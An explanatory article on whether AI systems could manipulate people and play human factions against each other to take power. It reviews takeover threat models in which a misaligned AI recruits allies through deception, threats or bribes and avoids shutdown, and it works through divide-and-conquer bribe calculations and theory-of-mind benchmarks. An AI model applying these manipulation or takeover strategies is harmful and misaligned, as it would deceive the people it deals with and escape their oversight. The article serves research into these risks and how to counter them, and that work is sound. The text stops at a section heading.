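# Whether AI systems can model human manipulation and exploit rivalries between human factions

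## What is claimed and which abilities it requires

Some accounts of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) hold that an AI system could gain power over people without being stronger than all of them together. People belong to competing states, parties, companies and movements, and an outsider can often get its way by siding with one group against another. The usual historical example is the Spanish conquistadors, who fought alongside the local enemies of the empires they conquered. On this view, an AI system might do something similar if it understood human rivalries and could talk to the people involved.

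The claim comes in two forms. In the strong form, a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) acts for itself, playing human groups against one another until no remaining alliance could stop it. In the weaker form, people stay in charge, and a government, party, company or small clique uses AI to split and outmanoeuvre its rivals. This form is weaker only in that it assumes less about AI. The harm could still be very large, since a clique that captured a state this way could use all of the state's powers.

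The systems in question are mostly language models, which are programs that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that works in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes out an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. Unlike a chatbot, which talks only with people who come to it, an agent can look up who belongs to a group, write to several members separately and keep notes on each member's answers.

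### The basic terms

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting a fact. Deception is manipulation that deliberately produces a false belief. Rational persuasion offers evidence and leaves the listener free to scrutinise it. Coercion does not count as persuasion in this scheme, because it forcibly restricts a person's options.

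A labour dispute that doesn't involve AI can illustrate these terms and a few others. A port company is negotiating with the dockers' and crane drivers' unions, which have gone on strike together.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faction | A group of people with shared aims that competes with other groups | The dockers' union competes with the crane drivers' union for members and for the better-paid jobs. |
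| Coalition | Two or more parties acting together for a time while keeping separate aims | The unions strike together for higher pay, though each wants its own members to operate the new machines. |
| Theory of mind | The ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, including what they believe about third parties | The company's negotiator realises that the dockers suspect the crane drivers of holding private talks. |
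| Persuasion | Changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, by fair means or foul | She shows the dockers the company's accounts, and they lower their demand. |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment instead of giving reasons the person can assess | She does the dockers' leader a small favour just before making an offer, so that he feels obliged to accept. |
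| Deception | Causing someone to hold a false belief in order to gain by it | She tells the dockers that the crane drivers have already settled, which is untrue. |
| Divide and rule | Gaining power over several parties by preventing them from acting together | The dockers return to work, the crane drivers cannot hold out alone, and the company dictates terms to both. |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists the small favour among everyday manipulation tactics, along with making someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice.

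The negotiator might have broken the strike without lying. If the crane drivers really had been holding private talks, she could have told the dockers at the right moment. Divide and rule often works by selectively sharing true information, so a test that counts only an AI's lies would miss part of what the claim covers.

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, treat the underlying logic as a problem in game theory. Groups that face a common adversary gain by uniting against it, so the adversary gains by keeping them apart. The paper focuses on the dispute between people who prioritize AI's present harms and people who prioritize its future harms, and it does not include a scheming AI.

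### Where the idea comes from

An influential early version of the idea appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom named six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging courses of action that serve the AI's goals. Bostrom expected the targets to include whole states and organisations as well as the AI's own guards. He counted an AI as having the social manipulation superpower only if it is much better at influencing people than they are at resisting.

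However, setting factions against each other is a small part of Bostrom's account. In his main takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret and then strikes with weapons it has invented. One easily influenced human accomplice would probably be enough help. He mentions hijacking political processes as an alternative, but says this may be needlessly slow.

The reading group's guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent machine and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since the elephant has a far larger brain but does not rule over mice. The objection matters especially for social skills, because the success of an argument or a bribe depends partly on the person receiving it.

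Holden Karnofsky gave human allies a larger role in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", published on his blog Cold Takes in June 2022. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and explicitly not that they would "subtly manipulate us". He also drops the assumption of superintelligence. He estimates that whoever trained the first AI with roughly human abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to some 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

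These copies would be vulnerable because people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky's answer is that the AIs could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats, or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, making the operation hard for the authorities to spot. The AIs might also use threats to recruit political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs, and a government might agree to protect the AIs' territory. In this account, the AIs use manipulation to secure a base, then prevail through superior numbers and resources.

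Karnofsky also considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so a balance of power will hold. He replies that the balance does not help if the AIs on every side share aims that differ from those of humans and are willing to coordinate. This is a strong assumption, because the AIs would have to cooperate even though their owners are rivals who fail to do so.

A year later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman listed "interaction and bargaining with human factions" among the routes to an AI takeover, along with cyber attacks and the control of robots. He proposed taking the skill of effective human politicians as a lower bound and asking how much leverage an AI would have at that level. He put more weight on cyber attacks, because an AI that controls the computers people use to monitor it has already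 escaped most restraints. In his account, rivalry could also give AI systems power without any trickery on their part, because great powers that distrust one another may rush to build automated industries and armies for fear of falling behind.

The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, tells much the same story. Its misaligned AI uses the race between the United States and China as an excuse to have itself deployed ever more widely, which is easy because the humans already wanted to do that. The people who work against it end up discredited. Here too, the rivalry exists before the AI exploits it. Exploiting an existing conflict requires much less ability than starting a new one, and people who argue for the strong form do not always say which they mean.

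In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, with possibly "very strange outcomes", as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. If he is right, AI systems could gain power by persuading people while they still depend on people for most physical work. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that this would affect human control because an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world on its own. Altman's prediction covers only persuasion, though, and a very persuasive system might still be poor at holding an alliance together or at telling which of two rivals is bluffing.

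Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest account of the weaker form. It describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. One of its three risk factors is exclusive access to AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. A would-be ruler could use these systems for political strategy and propaganda, and to find gaps in constitutional safeguards. The other two factors concern a leader replacing soldiers and officials with loyal machines so that he needs fewer human supporters, which has little to do with dividing people.

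Forethought's argument applies whether or not the AI is aligned. An aligned system might serve the plotters faithfully, while a deceptively misaligned one might help them into office and later take power itself. The two forms of the claim can therefore describe successive stages of one event.

### Why ability and inclination need separate evidence

A model's capability is what it is able to do, and its propensity is what it tends to do without being asked. Evidence about one can mislead about the other. A model that never manipulates anyone in ordinary use may be very good at it when instructed, while one that often uses guilt trips may fail to persuade anyone.

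Akbulut and colleagues made this separation in their experiments. They measured propensity by counting manipulative cues in the model's writing, and efficacy by how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed afterwards. They gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. They gave another version the same goal without telling it to use those tactics, and instructed it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Comparing the two shows how readily a model uses manipulation to pursue a goal, but not whether it would adopt such a goal unprompted, because the experimenters supplied the goal in both versions.

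The claim has a weaker and a stronger form, which differ in where the motive comes from. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, distinguishes in its own research between "harmful compliance", in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, and "agentic misalignment", in which it pursues motivations of its own. The weaker form requires only capability and a willingness to comply, while the stronger form also requires the motive to arise in the AI.

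### Seven steps

TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes one of several takeover scenarios and links it to a set of dangerous capabilities. It claims that such a takeover becomes possible once AIs have these capabilities. How likely it is also depends on access and motive, and with those included, the claim has seven steps.

1. **Predict people.** The AI has to work out what the members of a group believe and want, what they think of their rivals, and what they will do next. Theory of mind is the core of this, though knowing what someone believes does not settle how that person will act.
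2. **Persuade them.** Its messages have to change beliefs or, better, actions. Researchers usually report such changes in percentage points (pp), the unit for a difference between two percentages or for a shift on an attitude scale from 0 to 100. Moving the average answer from 50 to 55 is a shift of 5 pp. Telling a researcher that one has changed one's mind costs nothing, which is why Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants to commit money.
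3. **Deceive them.** The AI has to create false beliefs and keep them alive among people who can check facts and compare notes.
4. **Manage alliances.** It has to choose partners, keep their trust for as long as it needs them, and judge when to leave. Researchers study this in mixed-motive games, in which players gain by cooperating for a time but have conflicting final aims.
5. **Divide groups.** It has to reduce cooperation between people who would otherwise act together. Persuasion alone does not do this. An argument that moves everyone in the same direction brings them closer.
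6. **Reach real factions.** It has to get the attention of people whose decisions count, in organisations with advisers, procedures and their own reasons for suspicion.
7. **Have a reason to do so.** The reason may be an aim of the AI's own or a human's instruction.

In the strong form, the AI must do all of this largely by itself, while in the weaker form a human client can take over several steps. A party strategist already has the motive, the contacts and knowledge of the other side's quarrels, so the AI may only need to draft the messages. Some steps can also replace others. An AI that offers a government a technology it badly wants hardly needs to persuade anyone and does not need to lie. If that government already has a bitter rival, the AI does not have to create the division either.

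## How an outsider gains from divided opponents

In March 2020, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* for AI Impacts. He argued against the assumption that someone must hold more power than everyone else combined before they can take over the world. His three conquistador cases all fall within about thirty years, and in each, a small force with local allies beat a much larger opponent.

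### The conquistador precedent

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, many of whom resented its rule. Cortés took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and tried to govern through him, but the city's people rebelled and the Spaniards fled with heavy losses. They recovered because Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, sheltered them and joined a general uprising. Some city-states stayed loyal to the capital, some tried to stay neutral, and some joined Cortés and later left him. At the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of their allies too.

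Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just after one of two warring brothers had won the throne. He got a meeting with the winner by promising peace, captured him there and gave orders through him for months. After killing him, Pizarro took the city of Cuzco in alliance with some of the Inca generals. The Spaniards then ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca, who eventually escaped and rebelled. Manco destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, and he gradually lost support.

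Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, wanted to control ports rather than conquer empires. In 1506 he helped draw up a plan to seize the strategic harbours of the Indian Ocean and shut out other traders. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his opponents had more cannons. He too relied on allies he gained from local conflicts.

Kokotajlo credits these successes to a moderate lead in technology and to better strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks the conquerors had learned from earlier expeditions. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons and trained them, even though they knew the country far better. He says the conquerors knew when they could get away with breaking their word, while local rulers often misjudged them.

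The main objection is that Old World epidemics destroyed these societies and that strategy had little to do with it. Matthew Barnett argued this in a reply to the post, drawing on books by Alfred Crosby, Jared Diamond and Charles Mann. Kokotajlo answered that even if the societies had lost 90% of their strength, the Spaniards would still have faced opponents perhaps a thousand times their size, instead of ten thousand times. Barnett thought this arithmetic missed the point, because a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command and can no longer act together. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

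The order of events suggests that disease played different parts in Mexico and Peru. In Mexico, smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor captive and won over the Tlaxcalans, so it can't explain why the Tlaxcalans joined him, though it probably helped them win. In Peru, the epidemic came first. According to Diamond, whom Barnett quotes, it killed the emperor and then his chosen heir, setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Albuquerque had no help from disease, but as Barnett pointed out, he mostly captured trading ports, and successful military campaigns are common in history.

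The role of technology is less disputed, since Kokotajlo himself gives it a large share of the credit. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas and made the Spaniards valuable allies, so it is hard to say how much Spanish diplomacy achieved by itself.

The conquerors were divided too, and Kokotajlo himself raises the harder question of why no local ruler played them off against each other. Cortés was acting against orders, and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Pizarro's men fought a civil war. One suggestion is that Cortés depended on an interpreter, La Malinche. If nearly every conversation passed through her, an Aztec noble could hardly make a private offer to a discontented Spanish captain. The Spaniards were also a small group who could watch one another, while the Aztecs' subjects lived in scattered cities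 that Cortés could approach one at a time. Kokotajlo replied that the locals still had chances, since they sometimes held Spanish prisoners or met Spaniards who were fighting other Spaniards.

The picture of cunning Europeans and gullible locals is also open to doubt. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts infantilised the native population to present the conquest as a just war. The Tlaxcalans may have taken a reasonable risk. They wanted to defeat Tenochtitlan and did so with Spanish help, but then lost the struggle over what came next.

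Kokotajlo says he did not pick his cases to fit his argument. He had never heard of Albuquerque until the day he began writing, and went looking because he expected to find a third story of the same kind. But he was looking for a success, so finding one is a weak test of that expectation. The three cases are good evidence that existing rivalries can supply a small outsider with an army, but much weaker evidence that the outsiders won their allies through superior cunning. Whether any of this applies to AI is a separate question.

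### A worked example

A small game with invented numbers illustrates why divided opponents may give in to an outsider they could defeat together. Two factions, A and B, each choose whether to resist the outsider or cooperate with it, without knowing the other's choice.

| | B resists | B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A cooperates** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

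Both factions do best by resisting together. But if A expects B to cooperate with the outsider, A should cooperate too, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. Joint resistance and joint surrender are therefore both stable, because neither faction gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone.

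Suppose A thinks B will resist with probability *p*. Resisting gives A an average of 10*p*, and cooperating gives it 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*. Resisting is better when 10*p* is greater than 2 + 4*p*, which is when *p* is above 1/3, so A needs some confidence that B will resist but doesn't have to be certain.

Now the outsider offers A a bribe *b* for cooperating. Resisting is better only if 10*p* is greater than 2 + 4*p* + *b*, so the threshold rises to (2 + *b*)/6.

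| Bribe offered to A | How likely A must think it is that B will resist |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 33% |
| 1 | above 50% |
| 2 | above 67% |
| 3 | above 83% |
| 4 | no probability is high enough |

With a bribe above 4, A does better by cooperating whatever B does. For example, if the bribe is 5 and B resists, A gets 11 by cooperating and 10 by resisting. If B cooperates, A gets 7 by cooperating and 0 by resisting. B can work out that A will cooperate. B then gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by resisting, so it cooperates without a bribe. The outsider could even demand a tribute of almost 2 from B to recover part of what it paid A.

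A finishes with 7, less than the 10 it would have had from joint resistance. The bribe can work without making up that loss because it only has to make cooperation the better choice when A decides alone.

One of the outsider's three levers is what each faction believes about the other. If B wrongly believes that A has taken a bribe of 5, B will cooperate. If A then learns what B believes, A should expect B to cooperate, and so A should cooperate too, which means the outsider wins without paying anyone. To do this deliberately, the outsider must predict what A thinks B believes about A, which requires more than one level of theory of mind.

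The outsider can also change the payoffs, and bribes are only one way to do so. A penalty for resisting raises the threshold as much as a bribe of the same size. It may also be cheaper, because if the threat works, the outsider never has to impose the penalty. The outsider can also make victory look less attractive. Suppose A fears that B would dominate it after they won, so that joint resistance is worth 7 to A instead of 10. Even without a bribe, A will then resist only if it thinks B is more than 67% likely to resist. If joint victory is worth 6 or less to A, it will never resist, because it can get 6 by standing aside while B fights. Factions with a long quarrel may already be in this position, which helps explain why exploiting a rivalry takes less ability than creating one.

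Finally, an outsider who can cut the channel between A and B, listen in on it or become the go-between can stop them from reassuring each other. Even an open channel doesn't solve the problem by itself, because B gains if A resists, whether B plans to resist too (10 instead of 0) or to cooperate with the outsider (6 instead of 2). B therefore has a reason to promise support either way, and A has to judge whether the promise is sincere.

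### How published models treat the problem

Legal scholars and economists have studied these levers in more general settings. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) treats the phrase as a loose name for several related mechanisms. It analyses them in the stag hunt and in the repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any single round but both do better by cooperating over time. To each game it adds an outsider who would lose if the players cooperated, and who can try to prevent this by means such as sabotaging their communication, paying bribes or imposing penalties.

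Bribing one faction resembles a strategy studied in the economics of contracts. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines a principal who makes separate deals with many agents, when each deal affects the agents outside it. In a lecture on this work, *Contracting for Coordination*, Halac (2024) gave an example with two agents. Doing what the principal wants costs each agent 1 if both do it and 2 if only one does. Paying each agent 1 makes it reasonable for both to act, but each may still hold back for fear of acting alone. If the principal pays one agent 2, that agent can safely act whatever the other does, and a payment of 1 is then enough for the other.

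With more agents, the principal puts them in an order and offers each one just enough that it would accept if everyone earlier accepted and everyone later refused. Early agents receive more than late ones, even if they are otherwise identical. The method depends on each agent being more willing to accept when others do. Halac shows that when acceptance by some makes the others less willing, the principal gains nothing by singling out one agent for special terms.

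The principal must pay more to guarantee the outcome it wants. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, analysed the same model on the optimistic assumption that agents settle on whichever stable outcome suits the principal best. Under that assumption, the outsider in the worked example would pay nothing, because joint surrender is already stable, whereas an outsider that expects the worst must pay one faction more than 4. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, shows that paying agents in sequence remains the best plan across a wide range of pessimistic expectations, so the principal doesn't need to know exactly how the agents will behave.

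Chan also finds that when the agents share a public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can keep from the others, the outsider should first approach those who value it least. The worked example follows the same pattern. If joint victory is worth 10 to A but only 8 to B, the outsider needs a bribe above 4 to secure A but only one above 2 to secure B. It should therefore bribe B, which leaves A without an ally.

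These results usually assume that everyone can see the offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that the strategy can break down when offers are private. In their model, an agent who receives an unexpected offer still believes the same thing about what the others have received, and under that condition divide-and-conquer offers cannot be part of a stable outcome. In the worked example, B surrenders unpaid only because it knows about A's bribe, so a secret bribe would win over only A. An outsider may therefore want its deals to leak, but the leak works only if the other faction believes it.

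Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier used similar reasoning in 2004 to explain how rulers such as Mobutu in the Congo could plunder their countries without an effective challenge. In their model of kleptocracy, groups must agree to remove the ruler. If one group proposes it, the ruler taxes that group heavily and gives the proceeds to the group whose agreement the proposer needs. Every group can foresee this, so none makes the proposal, and an observer would see people putting up with a bad ruler without any bribes or punishments taking place.

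Dividing people can also leave the divider worse off. Brenton Kenkel, in a working paper discussed on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, modelled a conqueror who demands tribute from several groups. Each group splits its effort between productive work, resisting the conqueror and fighting the others. When the groups fight each other, the conqueror can take a larger share of what they produce, but they produce less. In Kenkel's model the loss outweighs the gain, except where people produce little and natural resources are abundant. A conqueror who finds a divided population should still turn the groups against one another, but would generally have been better off with a united one. This gives a conqueror who lives on tribute a reason not to start new quarrels, though that reason doesn't apply to an outsider who doesn't need what the groups produce.

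Park and Tegmark analyze the conflict from the position of the people who face the common adversary. In their model, two movements fight a series of battles. A movement with more parts can lose more battles before it is defeated, but each part is weaker. If one side has *m* parts, its opponent has *n* parts and the opponent is *s* times as strong overall, the side's chance of winning any one battle is 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*). Against an undivided opponent twice as strong, the side has a 33% chance of winning the conflict if it stays united, 24% if it splits into two and 17% if it splits into three. Against an opponent a quarter as strong, splitting into two would raise the chance from 80% to 86%. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best when the opponent is strong enough, and they assume that the opponent is that strong.

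In this model, uniting has an upfront cost for every member, and any member can veto the agreement. A member agrees only if the increase in the chance of victory, multiplied by the value they place on it, is greater than that cost. In the example with the stronger opponent, joining two halves raises the chance of winning by about 9.5 percentage points, so each member must value victory at more than ten times the cost of uniting.

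Park and Tegmark derive five kinds of member who will prefer to "wait and see":

- Myopic members care too little about the future.
- Naive members underestimate the harm that defeat would do to them.
- Collaborationist members expect to gain from the adversary's victory.
- Defeatist members think the adversary will win whatever they do.
- Complacent members think it will lose whatever they do.

Defeatists overestimate the adversary's strength and complacent people underestimate it, but neither group sees a reason to unite, because both think it would change nothing. An adversary could therefore prevent a coalition by appearing unbeatable to some potential members and harmless to others.

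Park and Tegmark's historical evidence is suggestive at most. They describe Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering group that packaging companies and their associates created. In their account, its campaigns split environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter at once from those who saw this as a distraction from reducing packaging. The example fits the model, but they chose it for that reason and do not compare it with campaigns that failed to divide anyone. The assumption of unanimity also makes coalitions more fragile than many real ones, which can often carry on without a reluctant member.

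### What defeats the strategy

Direct communication between the factions and repeated dealings are the obvious remedies, and experiments have tested both. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) reports a game with 378 participants at universities in the United States and Australia, and compares the results with those of 144 others from an earlier study. One participant played a leader and two played responders. The leader could take 6 units from one responder, the victim. Half was lost, and the leader kept 2 of the remaining 3 units and gave 1 to the other responder, the beneficiary. The attempt failed only if both responders paid to challenge it, which a beneficiary who cared only about money would never do.

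In some sessions, the responders could first send each other a nonbinding message saying whether they intended to challenge. The leader could not read these messages. The table shows the share of late rounds in which leaders tried to take from the responders.

| | Without messages | With private messages |
|---|---|---|
| New partners each round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same partners for 50 rounds | 67.4% | below 45% |

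Talking helped even though a purely selfish beneficiary would have no reason to keep a promise to challenge. Cason and Mui explain this by supposing that some people will pay to stop an unfair leader, and that messages let them find each other. The beneficiary's message mattered most. When both responders said they would challenge, both did so 48 to 70% of the time. When the beneficiary did not promise to challenge, both challenged no more than 4% of the time.

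Repeated dealings were less reliable. In shorter games without messages, leaders still tried to take from responders in 79.8% of rounds when partners stayed together for eight rounds, and in 87.9% when the number of rounds was random. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in the 1990s that repetition would help the responders, because each could refuse to support a partner who had failed to resist earlier. But repetition also lets the leader take revenge. In nine of the eight-round games in which leaders went on taking, only the beneficiary challenged in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader made that person the next victim. When Cason and Mui reshuffled the responders' labels every round, so that leaders could not tell who had challenged them, joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

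The worked example shows when repeating the choice should be enough to keep A loyal. Suppose the factions face the same choice every year, and the outsider offers A a bribe of 6 each time. If A accepts while B is still resisting, it gets 12 in the first year instead of 10. B then stops resisting, and A gets 8 a year instead of 10, so it loses 2 in every later year. A will stay loyal if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. If A suspects that the bribes will end once the coalition has collapsed, it has much more to lose, and valuing each year at least one fifth as much as the year before is enough. People who are desperate, or who expect to lose office soon, may value the future even less than that.

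The leader in the experiment could not read the messages, forge them or send its own, so the results don't show how well talking works when the outsider controls the channel. Cason and Mui expect leaders to want to observe what their subordinates tell one another, and cite China's rule that microblog users must register under their real names. They also mention that some airline unions built their own channel, a joint organisation across occupations and companies called Airline Workers United, after several airlines used bankruptcy courts to impose concessions on particular unions.

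Binding commitments can keep factions from cooperating with the outsider when promises cannot. In the worked example, each faction could leave a deposit with a neutral party and lose it by cooperating with the outsider. If the outsider offers a bribe of 5, a deposit of more than 7 makes resistance the better choice whatever the other faction does. Both factions should commit, because if only A binds itself, the outsider can pay B a little over 4 to stand aside, and A is left with nothing. A can avoid this by making its pledge to resist conditional on B also making a binding pledge. However, binding conditions can also serve the outsider. Chan notes that a principal whose contracts can depend on what the other agents do can, in most such models, easily take everything the agents stood to gain.

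Factions can also insist on equal treatment. If the outsider has to offer both the same bribe, it must pay each more than 4 to be sure of success, or over 8 in total, which at least doubles its costs. The factions need to see each other's terms to enforce this rule, so it fails if the outsider can hide a side payment.

People unite against a common enemy only if they recognize it and believe they can beat it. The Tlaxcalans were already enemies of Tenochtitlan and saw the Spaniards as useful allies against it. Manco Inca had lived under Spanish rule before he rebelled, but by then the Spaniards held the capital and had local forces of their own.

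## Predicting what people believe and how they will act

To get two factions to give in without bribing them, an outsider has to know what each thinks the other believes. Psychologists have tested this kind of reasoning in children since the 1980s, and researchers now give language models similar tests.

### How the tests work

Most of the tests build on the false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket can distinguish what Sally believes from what is true. Where Sally will look is a first-order question, because it concerns one person's belief about the world. A second-order question concerns what one person believes about another person's belief, and each further belief adds an order.

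In a three-party version of the port strike, Clara negotiates for the company, Amir leads the dockers and Bella leads the crane drivers. On Monday Clara tells both leaders together that she will offer a pay rise on Friday. On Tuesday she tells Bella alone that she will go to court instead, and on Wednesday she tells Amir alone that she will hire replacement workers. Neither leader suspects that the other has talked to Clara privately. On Thursday Clara decides to close the port and tells nobody.

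| Question | Answer | Event that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What will Clara do? | Close the port | Thursday's decision |
| What does Amir think Clara will do? | Hire replacement workers | Wednesday's talk |
| What does Bella think Clara will do? | Go to court | Tuesday's talk |
| What does Amir think Bella thinks Clara will do? | Offer a pay rise | Monday's meeting |

The last question is second-order. Answering it means going back to Monday, the last time Amir knew that Bella had heard anything about Clara's plans. Clara could use the answer. Amir thinks Bella expects a pay rise, so he might easily believe a rumour that the crane drivers are ready to settle.

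If Clara had announced each change of plan to both leaders together, all four questions would have the same answer, and a model could get the last question right without tracking who knew what.

### Early results on language models

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave false-belief tasks to a series of language models. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

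*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) replied to an early version of Kosinski's work, which had rated GPT-3.5 as highly as nine-year-olds. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

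Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications but fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers instead of learning to multiply.

Later work made the failures look less decisive. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT models did badly on altered items of this kind, but that a group of 757 people also failed on half of the alterations. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) traced many of the models' errors on the transparent container to not knowing that people can see what is inside it. A model that lacks this knowledge will fail even if it reasons correctly about beliefs.

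Strachan and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people on five established tests. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining characters' odd behaviour, and both GPT-4 and people made almost no mistakes on ordinary false-belief tasks. It did worse than people at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible just after the friend has bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information to tell. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every answer right. It could draw the inference but tended not to commit to it, so the original test had underestimated its ability.

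Researchers only partly understand how models solve these tasks. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internals of two mid-sized models and found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components respond to an outdated photograph, which involves no mind. The study does not settle whether other components deal specifically with beliefs. For someone who only wants correct predictions, the mechanism matters mainly because it may affect where the predictions fail.

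### Where the models of 2026 stand

Many older tests of higher-order reasoning have the same flaw as the version of the strike in which everyone hears everything, as You, Wang and colleagues found in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026). In a benchmark called Hi-ToM, only 2.5% of the 120 fourth-order questions involved four beliefs that each depended on a different event. In 85%, the right answer matched the answer to a simpler question or the object's actual location. High scores on such a benchmark are weak evidence of how well a model follows nested beliefs.

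Their own benchmark, HOPTOM, has 1,000 questions in which every belief does depend on a different event. In September 2026 they tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on it. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. The columns cover different but overlapping sets of stories, and the extended-thinking results cover only the two hardest levels.

| Nested beliefs | Models answering directly | Models told to reason step by step | Models with extended thinking | People |
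|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5 | 90.3 | | 58.3 |
| 2 | 44.6 | 62.0 | | 31.7 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 49.8 | | 58.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 39.3 | 60.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 21.9 | 34.8 | 57.9 | 11.7 |

The comparison with people is weak because only twenty took part, and they read three stories that they could not reread while answering. Comparing the models' results with each other is more informative. Extended thinking, which lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers, tripled accuracy at the fourth order. Results from models that answer immediately therefore understate what the same models can do.

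When two smaller models got a second-order question wrong, they mostly answered with what the last person named in the question believed. In the strike, that would mean answering that Amir thinks Bella expects a court case. Bella does expect one, but Amir has no way of knowing that. An outsider who made this mistake would misjudge which rumours Amir would believe.

The answer format also matters. On the narrative stories, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34% to 92% when it could choose among seven answers, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly improved. Someone predicting a rival's beliefs in real life rarely has a list of answers that includes the right one.

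However, a model can leave part of the work to other software. You and colleagues also had models convert each story into a record of who had learned what and who knew about it, then used an ordinary computer program to look up the answers. Combined with extended thinking, this method raised fourth-order accuracy to 83%. An AI agent that keeps notes on its contacts could do something similar, though it would have to find out for itself who knows what instead of reading it in a story.

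### Finding out what someone wants and using it

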